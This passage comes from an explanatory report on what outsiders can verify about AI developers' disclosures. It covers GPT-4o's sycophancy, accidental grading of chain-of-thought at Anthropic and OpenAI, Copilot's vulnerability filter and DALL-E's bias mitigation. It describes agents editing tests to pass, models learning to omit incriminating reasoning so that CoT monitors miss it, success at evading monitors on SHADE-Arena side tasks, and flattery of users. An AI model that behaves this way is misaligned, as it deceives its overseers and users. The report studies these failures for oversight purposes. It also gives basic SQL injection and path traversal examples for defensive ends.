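The flattering answer scores higher than the honest one once $w$ exceeds 1. The honest answer scores 0.12 higher at $w = 0.8$ and 0.12 lower at $w = 1.2$. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often and the drift penalty from the previous section has $\beta = 0.1$, ideal training would produce a model that flatters 23% of the time at $w = 0.8$ and 77% of the time at $w = 1.2$.

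Outsiders see the flattery but not $w$. They could measure the 77% very precisely and still not know what had gone wrong, because quite different faults lead to the same figure:

| What the pipeline looks like | Primary weight | Ratings weight | Honest total | Flattering total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 1 | 0.8 | 2.24 | 2.12 |
| The developer gives ratings more weight | 1 | 1.2 | 2.36 | 2.48 |
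| The developer gives the primary score less weight | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.44 | 1.56 |
| Users' ratings change to 0.1 and 1.0 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.08 | 2.20 |

The flattering answer leads by 0.12 in each of the last three rows, but the right repair differs. In the last row, the developer has changed no weights and needs to look at how it collects ratings.

The example also shows how changes that look harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose one team adds the ratings with a weight of 0.8, and another team independently lowers the weight of the primary score to 0.6. With only the first change, the honest answer wins by 0.12. With only the second, and no ratings in the reward, it wins by 0.36. With both, it loses by 0.12. OpenAI develops its updates similarly, often testing many small adjustments independently and then combining them into a single model. It evaluates the combined model before launch,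 but in April 2025 that evaluation included no test for flattery.

### What outsiders could learn about GPT-4o

Users noticed the flattery on their own, but they could not have discovered that OpenAI had added a reward signal or that the primary signal had lost influence. They also could not have told whether the fault was in the model, because OpenAI's change to the system prompt on Sunday night should have reduced the flattery without changing the model's weights.

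The magazine Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* suggests that outside experts might have spotted the mistake in OpenAI's testing. They could plausibly have caught the symptom. Anyone who had seen the list of tests could have pointed out that none measured flattery, and anyone with early access could have tested for it, but neither step would have led them to the reward weights.

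Outsiders could learn from the May 2 account where to look, but they could check almost nothing in it. By the levels of disclosure set out earlier, it outlined a method but did not report any measurement of its effect. ChatGPT no longer served the faulty version, so researchers could not test it there. They can check whether OpenAI keeps some of its promises, such as publishing known limitations with each incremental update. Other promises, such as testing for flattery before deployment and letting behavior problems block a launch, are harder to verify from outside because they concern internal decisions.

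OpenAI still deserves credit for admitting that it had overruled its own testers' doubts and for describing a reward signal that nobody outside the company could have found. Willison was delighted with the account and compared it to a good postmortem of a service outage.

### Why it matters if graders read the reasoning

The other fault concerns *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought* (CoT), before they answer. Developers read the CoT, usually with the help of another model, to check whether a system is misbehaving. In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI gave an AI agent partly finished programs and told it to make all the tests pass. A monitor with access to the agent's CoT was very good at catching attempts to subvert the tests. OpenAI now considers this kind of monitoring one layer of its safety approach.

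A model's reasoning is most useful as evidence if the model gains nothing by making it look good. Suppose a coding agent writes "I'll change the test so that it passes" and then cheats by editing the test. A grader that sees only the result gives it 1 point with or without that sentence, but a grader that also reads the reasoning gives it 0. To get the point back, the agent can either solve the problem honestly or edit the test without writing about it. Training rewards both, and the second may be easier to learn. A monitor that reads the reasoning would then report less cheating even if the agent cheated as often as before.

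An error in the code that passes text to the grader can expose the reasoning to it, with the same effect as if the developer had intended the grader to see it.

How much is lost depends on how far one trusted the reasoning before. In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic expresses little confidence that any frontier model gives a complete and accurate picture of how it reasons. It makes the weaker claim that if a topic is missing from Mythos Preview's written reasoning, the model is probably not thinking about it in a long chain of steps. Training against the reasoning could undermine this claim too, if a model learned to work through more without writing it down.

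### What Anthropic disclosed

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card to clarify that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought, a claim readers could not verify.

Four months later, the Mythos Preview risk update disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (single attempts at a task). The affected areas were operating a computer through its screen, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases the reward code included preference models, Anthropic's term for reward models. Anthropic said the error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but did not give percentages for them. In a footnote at that point, it said it had removed some content to protect intellectual property.

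Anthropic had made this kind of error before. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, cites a separate fault in the training of Opus 4.6, which exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end. It also lists the earlier Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic seems not to have decided clearly whether it wanted to keep graders from seeing the reasoning.

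Anthropic published new estimates in August 2026, which Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. They range from 0.2% of episodes for Opus 4.6 to 5.1% for Mythos Preview, and cover four additional models: Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Mythos Preview figure is lower than the 8% reported in April, possibly because the new estimates count only leaked episodes that Anthropic went on to train on. Mowshowitz treats the estimates as lower bounds. His caution is justified because Anthropic wrote that it had previously believed almost all the leaks were gone, then found more.

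In April, Anthropic did not know whether the error had changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but it reported a worrying result on SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Earlier models succeeded about 0% of the time when they wrote long chains of thought, and Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had concluded by August that the leak substantially damaged its ability to monitor this model, though it saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful.

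Redwood guesses that Claude models in general put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's models do, but mainly for reasons other than these accidents. For instance, Claude sometimes reasons in the part of the answer that graders are supposed to score.

### What OpenAI disclosed, and Redwood's review

In the same article, Redwood applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its models' reasoning free of this pressure. Soon afterwards, in May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same kind of mistake. Redwood's researchers study this problem closely, and OpenAI's models had seemed to them quite willing to write down an intention to misbehave. The researchers had no way to see that a grader had been reading the models' reasoning.

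OpenAI found the fault after it built a system that automatically detects training on the chain of thought and ran it on past training runs. The fault affected several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. OpenAI had published the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking in March (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026). For that model, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the trajectories (complete records of the model's attempts).

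OpenAI concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have had a substantial effect on how well its models' reasoning can be monitored. It showed Redwood an early draft, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* sets out the evidence:

- The affected graders gave similar scores whether or not they could see the reasoning.
- The models' score on a set of monitorability tests stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unchanged. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
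- In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately let graders see the reasoning, and the properties of the reasoning that it measured did not change substantially. All but one of these experiments exposed more samples than any of the released models had.

Redwood mostly agreed. It wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. The evidence rules out a large, easily measured effect, but Redwood was less sure that it rules out a small one.

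Redwood's main worry was that a model could learn to leave out one rare kind of statement. If GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader marked it down each time, this would happen in only about 15 of every million trajectories. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) The model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal, while the rest of its reasoning, and so its monitorability score, stayed the same. Redwood put the chance that something like this happened at about 3%. It added that monitoring would probably still catch such a model if it tried to do damage. The greater harm would be losing evidence that the model had bad goals in the first place.

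OpenAI's comparison of graders is too coarse to rule this out. Graders that could see the reasoning agreed with "blind" graders, which couldn't, about as often as two blind graders with slightly different prompts agreed with each other. If the blind graders disagreed 3% of the time, the comparison would not detect a 1% effect from seeing the reasoning. Yet 1% may be a lot of training. Redwood guessed that the whole training run might have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case 1% of the affected 1.5% would be 1.5 billion tokens, more reinforcement learning than most published experiments on the question have used.

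Redwood considers the true amount of training the most important fact missing from OpenAI's post. OpenAI knows the amount but treats it as commercially sensitive. Redwood suggested that OpenAI could instead publish the average difference between rewards from graders that see the reasoning and rewards from graders that don't, divided by how much rewards vary over the whole of training. This figure would show how much of the reward depends on the reasoning.

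OpenAI answered Redwood's most important questions by adding to the post before publication. Redwood still judged that the post would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of selecting favorable evidence. In several places, OpenAI's staff said that something was fine without saying why, so Redwood's agreement rests partly on trust.

Redwood also warned against focusing too narrowly on these accidents. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, and the new models may pick up reasoning habits from them. Rewards for the final answer can also affect the reasoning that leads to it. Redwood thinks either could matter more than a grader that saw 1.5% of trajectories.

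### What outsiders could learn about the leaked reasoning

In this case users had no symptom to report, because they see Claude's reasoning only through automatic summaries and could not notice a sentence that the model had learned to omit. Even researchers with the full text would struggle to trace the omission to a grader. In preliminary experiments at the UK's AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom compared two training runs in which open models learned to cheat on coding tasks. The model's reasoning matched what it did only in the run without a KL penalty, the restraint on drift described in the previous section. If an ordinary training setting can make that difference, a mismatch in a closed model is weak evidence that a grader read its reasoning.

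Outsiders could do more with these disclosures than with OpenAI's account of GPT-4o. Redwood could test the argument step by step, and readers could compare Anthropic's April and August figures. OpenAI has also released data and code for its monitorability tests, though some of the tests rely on private data, and has added results to several models' system cards. But the published figures are easy to misread. Redwood's review of OpenAI's post gives 8% as the share for each of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had given that figure only for Mythos Preview, and its later estimate for Opus 4.6 was 0.2%.

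Both companies volunteered information that outsiders could not have found by testing their products, and Redwood thanked them for it. However, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic redacted one incident entirely from the August document. Claude, which Anthropic had asked to review the document, judged that incident to be among the most informative about the model's alignment.

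### How hard the leak was to find

Someone inside the company might have found the leaks with a simple check. Redwood suggested reading 100 random examples of the exact text that the graders received. The table shows the chance that such a sample would contain at least one leak, assuming the developers' published shares are right and leaks are spread evenly.

| Model | Share of attempts with exposed reasoning | Chance that 100 random samples include one |
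|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April estimate) | 8% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (August estimate) | 5.1% | 99% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |

Redwood thought a few hours' work should have exposed the error when it affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, before Anthropic trained Mythos Preview. Given the August figure, that seems optimistic for Opus 4.6. A check of 100 samples would probably have missed the error, and a 95% chance of finding an affected sample would have required about 1,500.

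Redwood's other suggestion works better for rare leaks because a computer can run it on a very large number of attempts. The developer changes only the reasoning in a finished attempt, sends it to the grader again and checks whether the reward changes by more than its usual random variation. Redwood estimated that a process to catch most faulty training tasks in advance would take one person a couple of weeks. Outsiders could not run either check because they had neither the grader nor the text it received.

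## Filters that stop a model from suggesting insecure code

A vulnerability filter works on a model's output, so outsiders can see what it lets through but not what it blocks. The best-known example is in Copilot, the coding assistant described in the first section. GitHub announced it in a February 2023 blog post as "an AI-based vulnerability prevention system" that blocks insecure code in real time. The post lists hard-coded credentials, SQL injection and path injection as its targets.

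A vulnerability filter looks for accidental flaws in code that the user wants for ordinary purposes. A safeguard that refuses to write malware is a different component, because it responds to what the user is trying to do.

### The three flaws and the tools that find them

*Hard-coded credentials* are passwords or keys that a programmer has written directly into the code. Anyone who can read the code can use them.

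The customer lookup from the first section is open to *SQL injection* if it pastes the visitor's input straight into the database command:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
cursor.execute(query)
```

If a visitor types `' OR '1'='1` as the name, the condition becomes true for every row, and the program returns the whole customer list. The safe version sends the name to the database separately from the command, so the database never treats the name as an instruction.

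*Path injection*, or path traversal, is a similar attack that uses file paths. A program might let visitors open an invoice by entering its file name, such as `march.pdf`. If a visitor enters `../../passwords.txt` instead, each `../` moves up one folder, and the program may open a file it should have protected.

Programmers have long searched for such flaws with *static analysis*, which examines source code without running it. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) describes three common tools. Bandit breaks a Python program into a tree of its grammatical parts and runs checks on the tree. Semgrep looks for code that matches written rules. CodeQL, which GitHub develops, stores the program in a database and can follow data from one function to another. In the example above, it could follow `name` from the web form to the database command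 and report that no code in between made it safe.

These tools raise many false alarms, because a rule matches a pattern even when the pattern is harmless in that program. They also miss whole classes of flaws. If a programmer forgot to check that a user has permission to delete an account, there is no line of code for a rule to match.

Copilot also has to work quickly, often with half a line of code. In its 2023 announcement, GitHub said the filter uses language models to "approximate the behavior of static analysis tools" and can spot insecure patterns in incomplete fragments. One way to build such a filter is to run an analyzer over a large amount of code and train a language model to predict the analyzer's results. GitHub did not say whether it did this. A filter built that way would probably miss the same vulnerabilities the analyzer misses.

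Fragments are also harder to judge than finished programs, because the next line may determine whether a half-written database command is safe. DevClass, a trade publication, wrote at the time that the filter was unlikely to be as rigorous as static analysis of finished code, but that catching likely flaws early would make programmers more likely to fix them.

### What GitHub has disclosed

The 2023 announcement has plenty of numbers about other things. Copilot was writing an average of 46% of its users' code, up from 27% the previous June, and a small model that held back unwelcome suggestions had reduced them by 4.5%. For the filter, GitHub gave one example of a vulnerable pattern and an email address for reporting others. It did not publish:

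- the share of insecure suggestions that the filter catches
- the share of sound suggestions that it blocks by mistake
- the programming languages it covers, or a full list of the flaws it looks for
- the test set, if there was one

On the scale of disclosure levels set out in the first section, GitHub stated that the filter existed and sketched its method.

As of May 2024, GitHub's Copilot Trust Center still gave the 2023 description. The *Application card* that GitHub had online in July 2026, quoted in the first section, doesn't name the three flaws, so readers can't tell whether the company has widened the filter, replaced it or just shortened the description.

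GitHub ran the evaluations listed on the card, including the one for code vulnerabilities, with the safety components in place. Even if it published the results, they would describe the model and the filter together. GitHub runs adversarial safety tests when it updates the base model or makes significant changes to the training data. The document doesn't mention a similar test when the filter changes.

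GitHub is more specific about Copilot's cloud agent, which writes whole changes to a project on its own. According to GitHub's description, the agent scans new code with CodeQL, searches it for secrets such as passwords, and checks the outside packages the code uses for known flaws. A customer can run CodeQL on the same code and compare the results, but can't do the same for the inline suggestion filter because no tool is named for it.

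### Copilot before and after the filter

The most influential test of Copilot's security came 18 months before GitHub announced the filter. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) wrote 89 unfinished programs in which an obvious way to complete the code could introduce a known weakness. Most were based on a list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses from MITRE, an American non-profit. The researchers asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each program, then checked these with CodeQL or by hand. About 40% of the 1,689 valid programs were vulnerable.

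The researchers chose situations where mistakes were likely, so this is not the rate a programmer would see in daily use. They also checked each program only for the weakness its scenario was about, so they may have missed others.

The surrounding code greatly affected how often Copilot suggested vulnerable code. In one SQL scenario, 6 of 25 suggestions were vulnerable. That fell to 0 of 18 when the researchers added a safe database function to the file, and rose to 17 of 18 when they added an unsafe one. Copilot tends to continue in the style of the code it sees, so a tester can get almost any vulnerability rate by choosing the file.

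After the filter's launch, Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues repeated the 29 Python scenarios with a newer version of Copilot (*Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*, 2023). They report that the share of vulnerable suggestions fell from 36.54% to 27.25%. The 36.54% figure is probably too low, because for one scenario about credentials they list 1 vulnerable suggestion out of 22, while Pearce and colleagues had reported 11 out of 21. With the original numbers from Pearce and colleagues, the share fell from 38.4% to 27.3%.

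Both teams published their counts for each scenario, so it is possible to separate the filter's three named targets from the other weaknesses:

| Weakness | Vulnerable in 2021 | Vulnerable in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 33 of 57 (58%) | 23 of 52 (44%) |
| Path traversal | 12 of 30 (40%) | 3 of 25 (12%) |
| Hard-coded credentials | 23 of 65 (35%) | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| Nine other weaknesses | 151 of 419 (36%) | 86 of 287 (30%) |

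The combined rate for the three targets fell from 45% to 21%, a much larger drop than for the other nine. A working filter would produce this pattern, and Majdinasab and colleagues name the filter as a potential cause.

Other results fit the filter explanation less well. In one SQL scenario, the vulnerable share fell from 8 of 12 to none of 16, but in another it rose from 12 of 25 to 19 of 27. Rates also changed a lot for some weaknesses that GitHub had not named. The vulnerable share fell from 51% to 33% for code that accepts uploaded files and rose from 29% to 61% for code that loads data from untrusted sources. If rates can move this far without an announced filter, the drop for the three targeted weaknesses is weak evidence of the filter's effect.

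The measurement had also changed. Majdinasab and colleagues used a newer version of CodeQL, which could not run the special queries that Pearce and colleagues had used for hard-coded credentials and one of the path scenarios. They say the new version is one reason they found no hard-coded credentials. They also removed duplicate suggestions more strictly.

### How a good filter and a poor one can give the same result

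GitHub also moved Copilot to a new Codex model, which it announced in the same blog post as the filter. The new model may have written safer code even without the filter, so a test of the finished product can't separate the effects of the two changes.

Let $v$ be the share of the model's raw suggestions that are insecure. The filter catches a share $r$ of the insecure ones and wrongly blocks a share $f$ of the safe ones. The share of insecure code among the suggestions that users see is then

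$$p = \frac{v(1-r)}{v(1-r) + (1-v)(1-f)}$$

The top line counts the insecure suggestions that get through. The bottom line adds the safe ones that get through. Here are two invented products, each with 1,000 raw suggestions:

| | Weak model, useful filter | Better model, poor filter |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure share of raw suggestions, $v$ | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Share of insecure ones caught, $r$ | 0.45 | 0.12 |
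| Share of safe ones blocked, $f$ | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Insecure suggestions shown | 220 | 264 |
| Safe suggestions shown | 570 | 686 |
| Insecure share shown, $p$ | 27.8% | 27.8% |

Both results are close to the 27.3% that the replication measured. The filter in the left column stops almost half of the insecure suggestions, and the one in the right column stops about one in eight. A product with no filter would also come close to 27.3% if its model wrote insecure code 27.8% of the time.

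The two products do differ in how many suggestions they block, with 210 in the left column and 50 in the right. But users can't count these either, because an empty response doesn't necessarily mean the filter blocked something, and GitHub says it replaces blocked code with alternatives. If the alternatives come from the same model and go through the same filter, the user sees a full set of suggestions with the same 27.8% insecure share.

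Rearranging the formula shows what a filter has to do to be useful:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1-r}{1-f}\cdot\frac{v}{1-v}$$

The filter multiplies the odds that a suggestion is insecure by $(1-r)/(1-f)$, where $r$ is the share of insecure suggestions it blocks and $f$ is the share of safe suggestions it blocks. If the two shares are equal, the odds don't change, however much the filter blocks. If $f$ is larger, the remaining suggestions are more likely to be insecure than before.

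An assessor who could switch the filter off would be able to measure $v$ directly. With the share $s$ of raw suggestions that get through, which GitHub could read from its logs, the rest follows:

$$r = 1 - \frac{ps}{v}, \qquad f = 1 - \frac{(1-p)s}{1-v}$$

In the left column, $s$ is 0.79, and the formulas return 0.45 and 0.05. The assessor would have to use the same prompts in both runs, because $v$ depends strongly on the surrounding code.

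### A rival's demonstrations and Copilot's code reviewer

Cognition's *GitHub Copilot’s Security Filters Don’t Work* (2023) reports a test of the filter itself by the makers of Codeium, a rival coding assistant. They tried one example of each of the three flaws that GitHub had named, and the filter stopped none of them. Copilot suggested code open to SQL injection and path injection, and it copied a made-up key from one open file into another.

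These demonstrations show that the filter could miss simple cases of the flaws it was meant to catch. They can't show how often, because even a filter that catches 95% of SQL injections will miss some, and Codeium did not say in its post how many attempts it made. Codeium had a commercial reason to publish failures, but it admitted that its own product was not much better and advised customers to use ordinary static analysis tools.

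*GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) tested a different component, so its results are not evidence against the filter. Copilot's code review reads finished changes to a project and comments on them. The study gave it code from seven collections that contained hundreds of documented vulnerabilities, and it made fewer than 20 comments, mostly about spelling and style. In WebGoat, a deliberately insecure application for training programmers, it reviewed 1,011 of 1,019 files and made one comment, about a typing error. It missed known cases of SQL injection and cross-site scripting.

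GitHub's code review feature was still in public preview in February 2025, and some of the changes were far larger than a programmer would normally submit. GitHub warns that code review may miss problems in large or complex changes. The feature was also inconsistent, making no comments on one project the first time and seven when the researchers asked again. These results don't show how well the suggestion filter works. Code review is easier to test than the filter because researchers can submit a known flaw and see whether a comment appears.

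### Insecure code from current models

The 2021 and 2023 tests are too old to describe the models that programmers use now. Lunghi and colleagues published newer measurements in November 2026. They tested DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, a current open-weight model, and two older Qwen2.5 models, all without a vulnerability filter, so their results are estimates of $v$.

They used three sets of Python tasks. SecEvalPlus has 140 tasks based on the most dangerous weaknesses, and checks each program with security tests. The 84 tasks from BaxBench ask for small web applications, which the benchmark runs and attacks. RiskyPy has 73 tasks, and its makers kept each one only if Bandit or Semgrep flagged a model's solution to it.

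Of DeepSeek's working programs, 62.0% were insecure on SecEvalPlus, 41.0% on BaxBench and 45.5% on RiskyPy. The larger Qwen model did worse, at 81.1%, 61.2% and 58.0% respectively. These benchmarks concentrate on risky tasks, as the 2021 test did, so the figures overstate the rate in everyday programming. The results don't cover GPT-6 Astra, Claude or the models that Copilot currently uses.

The RiskyPy figures depend on a language model's judgment of what is secure. The researchers compared the model's judgments with those of two experienced engineers on 50 programs. The engineers agreed with each other on 66% of the programs, while the model agreed with one engineer on 74% and the other on 72%. Filters are hard to measure partly because experts disagree about what they should catch.

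Lunghi and colleagues also checked which of the working programs Semgrep or Bandit flagged. Suppose a developer built a simple filter that blocked every flagged program. The published figures for DeepSeek are detailed enough to work out what would happen:

| Benchmark | Insecure before, $v$ | Insecure programs caught, $r$ | Safe programs blocked, $f$ | Insecure after, $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 62.0% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 61.5% |
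| BaxBench | 41.0% | 32.4% | 35.7% | 42.2% |
| RiskyPy | 45.5% | 93.8% | 86.1% | 27.3% |

On SecEvalPlus, the filter would do almost nothing, because many of the flaws have no pattern for the tools to recognize. On BaxBench, it would make results slightly worse. The most frequent alert is for letting a server accept connections on every network address, which the tasks require it to do. On RiskyPy, the filter would catch nearly all the insecure programs, but it would also block most of the safe ones.

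Copilot's filter could be much better than this. Its three announced targets have fairly recognizable patterns, and CodeQL, which it may imitate, analyzes code more deeply than Semgrep or Bandit. But the table shows that a catch rate means little unless we also know the test set and the false alarm rate. The same two tools caught 94% of insecure programs on one set of tasks and 4% on another.

The study also found that static analysis can overstate the security of code from a system that itself relies on static analysis. The researchers fed alerts back to the models in several ways so the models could correct their code. On RiskyPy, all 12 comparisons with the unguided models showed a significant rise in working programs without alerts. When the researchers used the separate security judge, only 2 of the 12 showed a significant gain. The models had often removed the pattern that caused the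 alert without making the program secure. If Copilot's filter imitates CodeQL, tests that use CodeQL as the judge, including much of the 2023 replication, may overstate the filter's effectiveness in the same way.

Replacing blocked code can also break the program. In one method, the researchers deleted a flagged line, told the model about the alert and let it continue. On RiskyPy, this raised the share of DeepSeek's programs judged secure from 54.3% to 77.6%, but the share that worked fell from 96.3% to 82.2%. The share that was both secure and working rose from 52.5% to 64.4%, so the method still helped overall there. On BaxBench, the models removed a required network setting in 79 of 83 cases, which made the applications unreachable, although the models had been instructed to put the task first. Attacks on an unreachable application fail, so a test that counted only successful attacks would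 record this as an improvement.

### A filter that outsiders can run

Meta has published a vulnerability filter called CodeShield, which developers can place between a model and its users. According to *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), a report on Meta's cybersecurity tests, its detector covers seven programming languages and more than 50 types of weakness. *LlamaFirewall* (2025), which describes Meta's wider set of safeguards for AI agents, reports that CodeShield stays fast by scanning in two stages. The first is a light scan that takes about 60 milliseconds. If it finds something suspicious, a more thorough scan of about 300 milliseconds follows.

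Meta also reports the detector's error rates. Its researchers hand-labeled 50 model-written pieces of code per language as secure or insecure, then ran the detector on them. The detector's *precision* was 96%, meaning that 96% of the code it flagged was insecure. Its *recall*, the $r$ in the formula, was 79%, meaning that it flagged 79% of the insecure code.

Precision is harder to apply from a test to daily use, because more of the blocked code is safe when insecure code is rare, as with Fernhill's hypothetical filter in the first section. If 40% of Meta's test code was insecure, the detector wrongly flagged about 2.2% of the safe code, and blocking everything it flagged would reduce the insecure share from 40% to 12.5%. If 3% of suggestions were insecure, as at Fernhill, the same error rates would reduce that share to about 0.7%, but nearly half of the blocked suggestions would be safe.

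The test was small and is now old. If 20 of the 50 samples in one language were insecure, the recall for that language would be uncertain by roughly 18 percentage points either way. The same two figures appear in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023), and the 2024 and 2025 papers repeat them, so all three papers report a single measurement by the developer. The 2023 paper used the detector to compare how often different models write insecure code and described it as good enough for that, but blocking individual suggestions is a more demanding use. Meta acknowledges that CodeShield may miss flaws that are subtle or depend on context.

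Outsiders can run CodeShield on code of their choosing instead of relying on these figures. *LLM-CSEC* (2025), for example, used it alongside CodeQL and a commercial analyzer, Snyk Code, to examine C and C++ programs that language models had written. A company can also test CodeShield on its own code before relying on it, and count the flaws it misses and the safe code it blocks. Copilot's filter acts only on Copilot's suggestions, so a customer can't test it this way.

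## Bias mitigation that users and researchers have to infer

GitHub at least named the component that screens Copilot's suggestions for security flaws. When a developer tries to reduce bias, outsiders often have to infer which part of the system it changed.

There are four places to act. Suppose an image generator draws almost every firefighter as a man.

- In the *training data*, the developer can add pictures of women firefighters or make the existing ones count for more.
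- In *post-training*, it can reward the model for drawing a mix of people.
- In the *prompt*, it can add a word such as "woman" to some requests before the model receives them.
- At the *output*, it can have the model draw extra pictures, check who appears in them and show a more varied selection.

Changes to the prompt or the output are system-level mitigations, so the old bias returns as soon as someone runs the model without them.

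### The words on the signs

In July 2022, OpenAI announced that its image generator, DALL-E 2, would draw people who "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". OpenAI applied a new technique "at the system level" to prompts that described a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". It did not explain the technique, but reported that in its own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that images made with the technique included people of diverse backgrounds.

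The twelvefold gain is hard to interpret without the starting figure. If it is a ratio of two shares, the starting share was at most about 8.3%, because 12 times a larger share would exceed 100%. The share could have risen from 8% to 96%, or from 0.5% to 6%.

Users soon found prompts that revealed part of the technique. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reports that Richard Zhang of Adobe Research gave DALL-E 2 the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says". The model drew a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". A similar request for pixel art produced a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE", and one for a stick figure produced a man with the caption "BLACK MALE".

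The trick works because the prompt stops where the sign's text should begin. If software adds "black" to the end, the model receives "a person holding a sign that says black" and draws that. The word is unlikely to appear by chance. Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, told New Scientist that generated images rarely contain coherent text unless it is in the prompt. Retraining is also unlikely to explain the word, because training a model on more varied photographs would not teach it to label the people in its images.

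The signs are therefore strong evidence that OpenAI was adding words to some prompts. Three examples can't show how often it did so, and even thousands might mislead, because a garbled sign could mean that OpenAI had added nothing or that the model had failed to spell the added word. The signs also don't rule out a change to the training data at the same time.

A spokesperson then told New Scientist that the system modified "underspecified" prompts by adding a race and gender "with weights based on the world's population". Nobody could have learned the intended weights from the signs. But OpenAI refused to give New Scientist access to DALL-E 2, so the magazine could not test whether the added words matched them.

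### What OpenAI published about its training data

OpenAI was much more open about another source of bias in DALL-E 2, the removal of violent and sexual images from its training data. To check these safety filters, OpenAI trained one version of GLIDE, an earlier image model, on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more images of men than women, while the filtered version produced images of men almost exclusively, so the filters had made the bias worse.

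OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualized contexts more often, which would lead the filters to remove more pictures of women. It also thought the filters themselves might be biased. It found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%, so the ratio of "woman" to "man" had fallen by only about 9%. An outsider who saw these counts alone would probably not have guessed how badly the model's output for "a ceo" had changed.

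The repair was to give some of the remaining images more weight in training. OpenAI explained it with cats and dogs. If a collection is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, two thirds of the remaining pictures show cats. Counting every dog twice restores the balance. For real images, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether an image $x$ came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, and gave it the weight

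$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives "unfiltered" a probability of 0.8, the weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. OpenAI deliberately kept the classifier weak so that it would recognize broad categories of image without relearning the filters' exact rules. The weights reduced the changes in "woman" and "man" to about 1% each, one of which was a slight increase.

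By the levels of disclosure set out in the first section, OpenAI described this method and measured its effect, but outsiders couldn't repeat the measurement without the images. OpenAI stated clearly that the repair was meant to undo only the bias that the filters had added, not the bias in the original data. A perfectly repaired model would therefore still draw mostly men for "a ceo".

### Prompt rewriting in DALL-E 3

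OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (October 2023) documented that ChatGPT rewrote each user's request before DALL-E 3 received it, partly to add detail and partly to enforce OpenAI's guidelines. In an early trial, the people in the images were mainly white, young and female, so OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT's instructions to make it describe more varied people.

OpenAI compared several ways of doing this. It scored each one on a set of tasks that captured how it wanted the rewriting to behave:

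| Instructions to ChatGPT | Second rewriting step | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 60.8 |
| Original | GPT-4 | 71.6 |
| Original | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 71.1 |
| Adjusted (used at launch) | None | 64.0 |
| Adjusted | GPT-4 | 75.3 |
| Adjusted | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 77.1 |

The launch version achieved about a fifth of the best version's improvement. OpenAI chose it as a compromise between speed, performance and user experience. Readers seldom learn that a developer rejected a stronger mitigation, so this disclosure is unusually candid. But OpenAI warned that the scores are meaningful only relative to each other, so a reader can't convert 64.0 into, say, the share of doctors that DALL-E 3 draws as women.

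OpenAI also published some failures. A prompt about tiny potato kings came back with a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman among the potato citizens. Adding the word "Japanese" to a description of an old man in a park changed both the man and the park. OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting can change a prompt's meaning and introduce new biases.

Salvaggio (2023), in *Shining a Light on “Shadow Prompting”*, objected that hidden rewriting prevents users from discovering a model's real biases or the limits its developer has set. He pointed out that independent research on closed image models depends largely on gaming the system. He had found that DALL-E 2 would draw men kissing men but not women kissing women, and inferred that OpenAI associated the second request with pornography. OpenAI could have acted on that association by removing images from the training data or by blocking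 the prompt, and users cannot tell which from the missing picture. Programmers can now read OpenAI's rewritten prompts, as the first section noted, so they have less need for this kind of inference.

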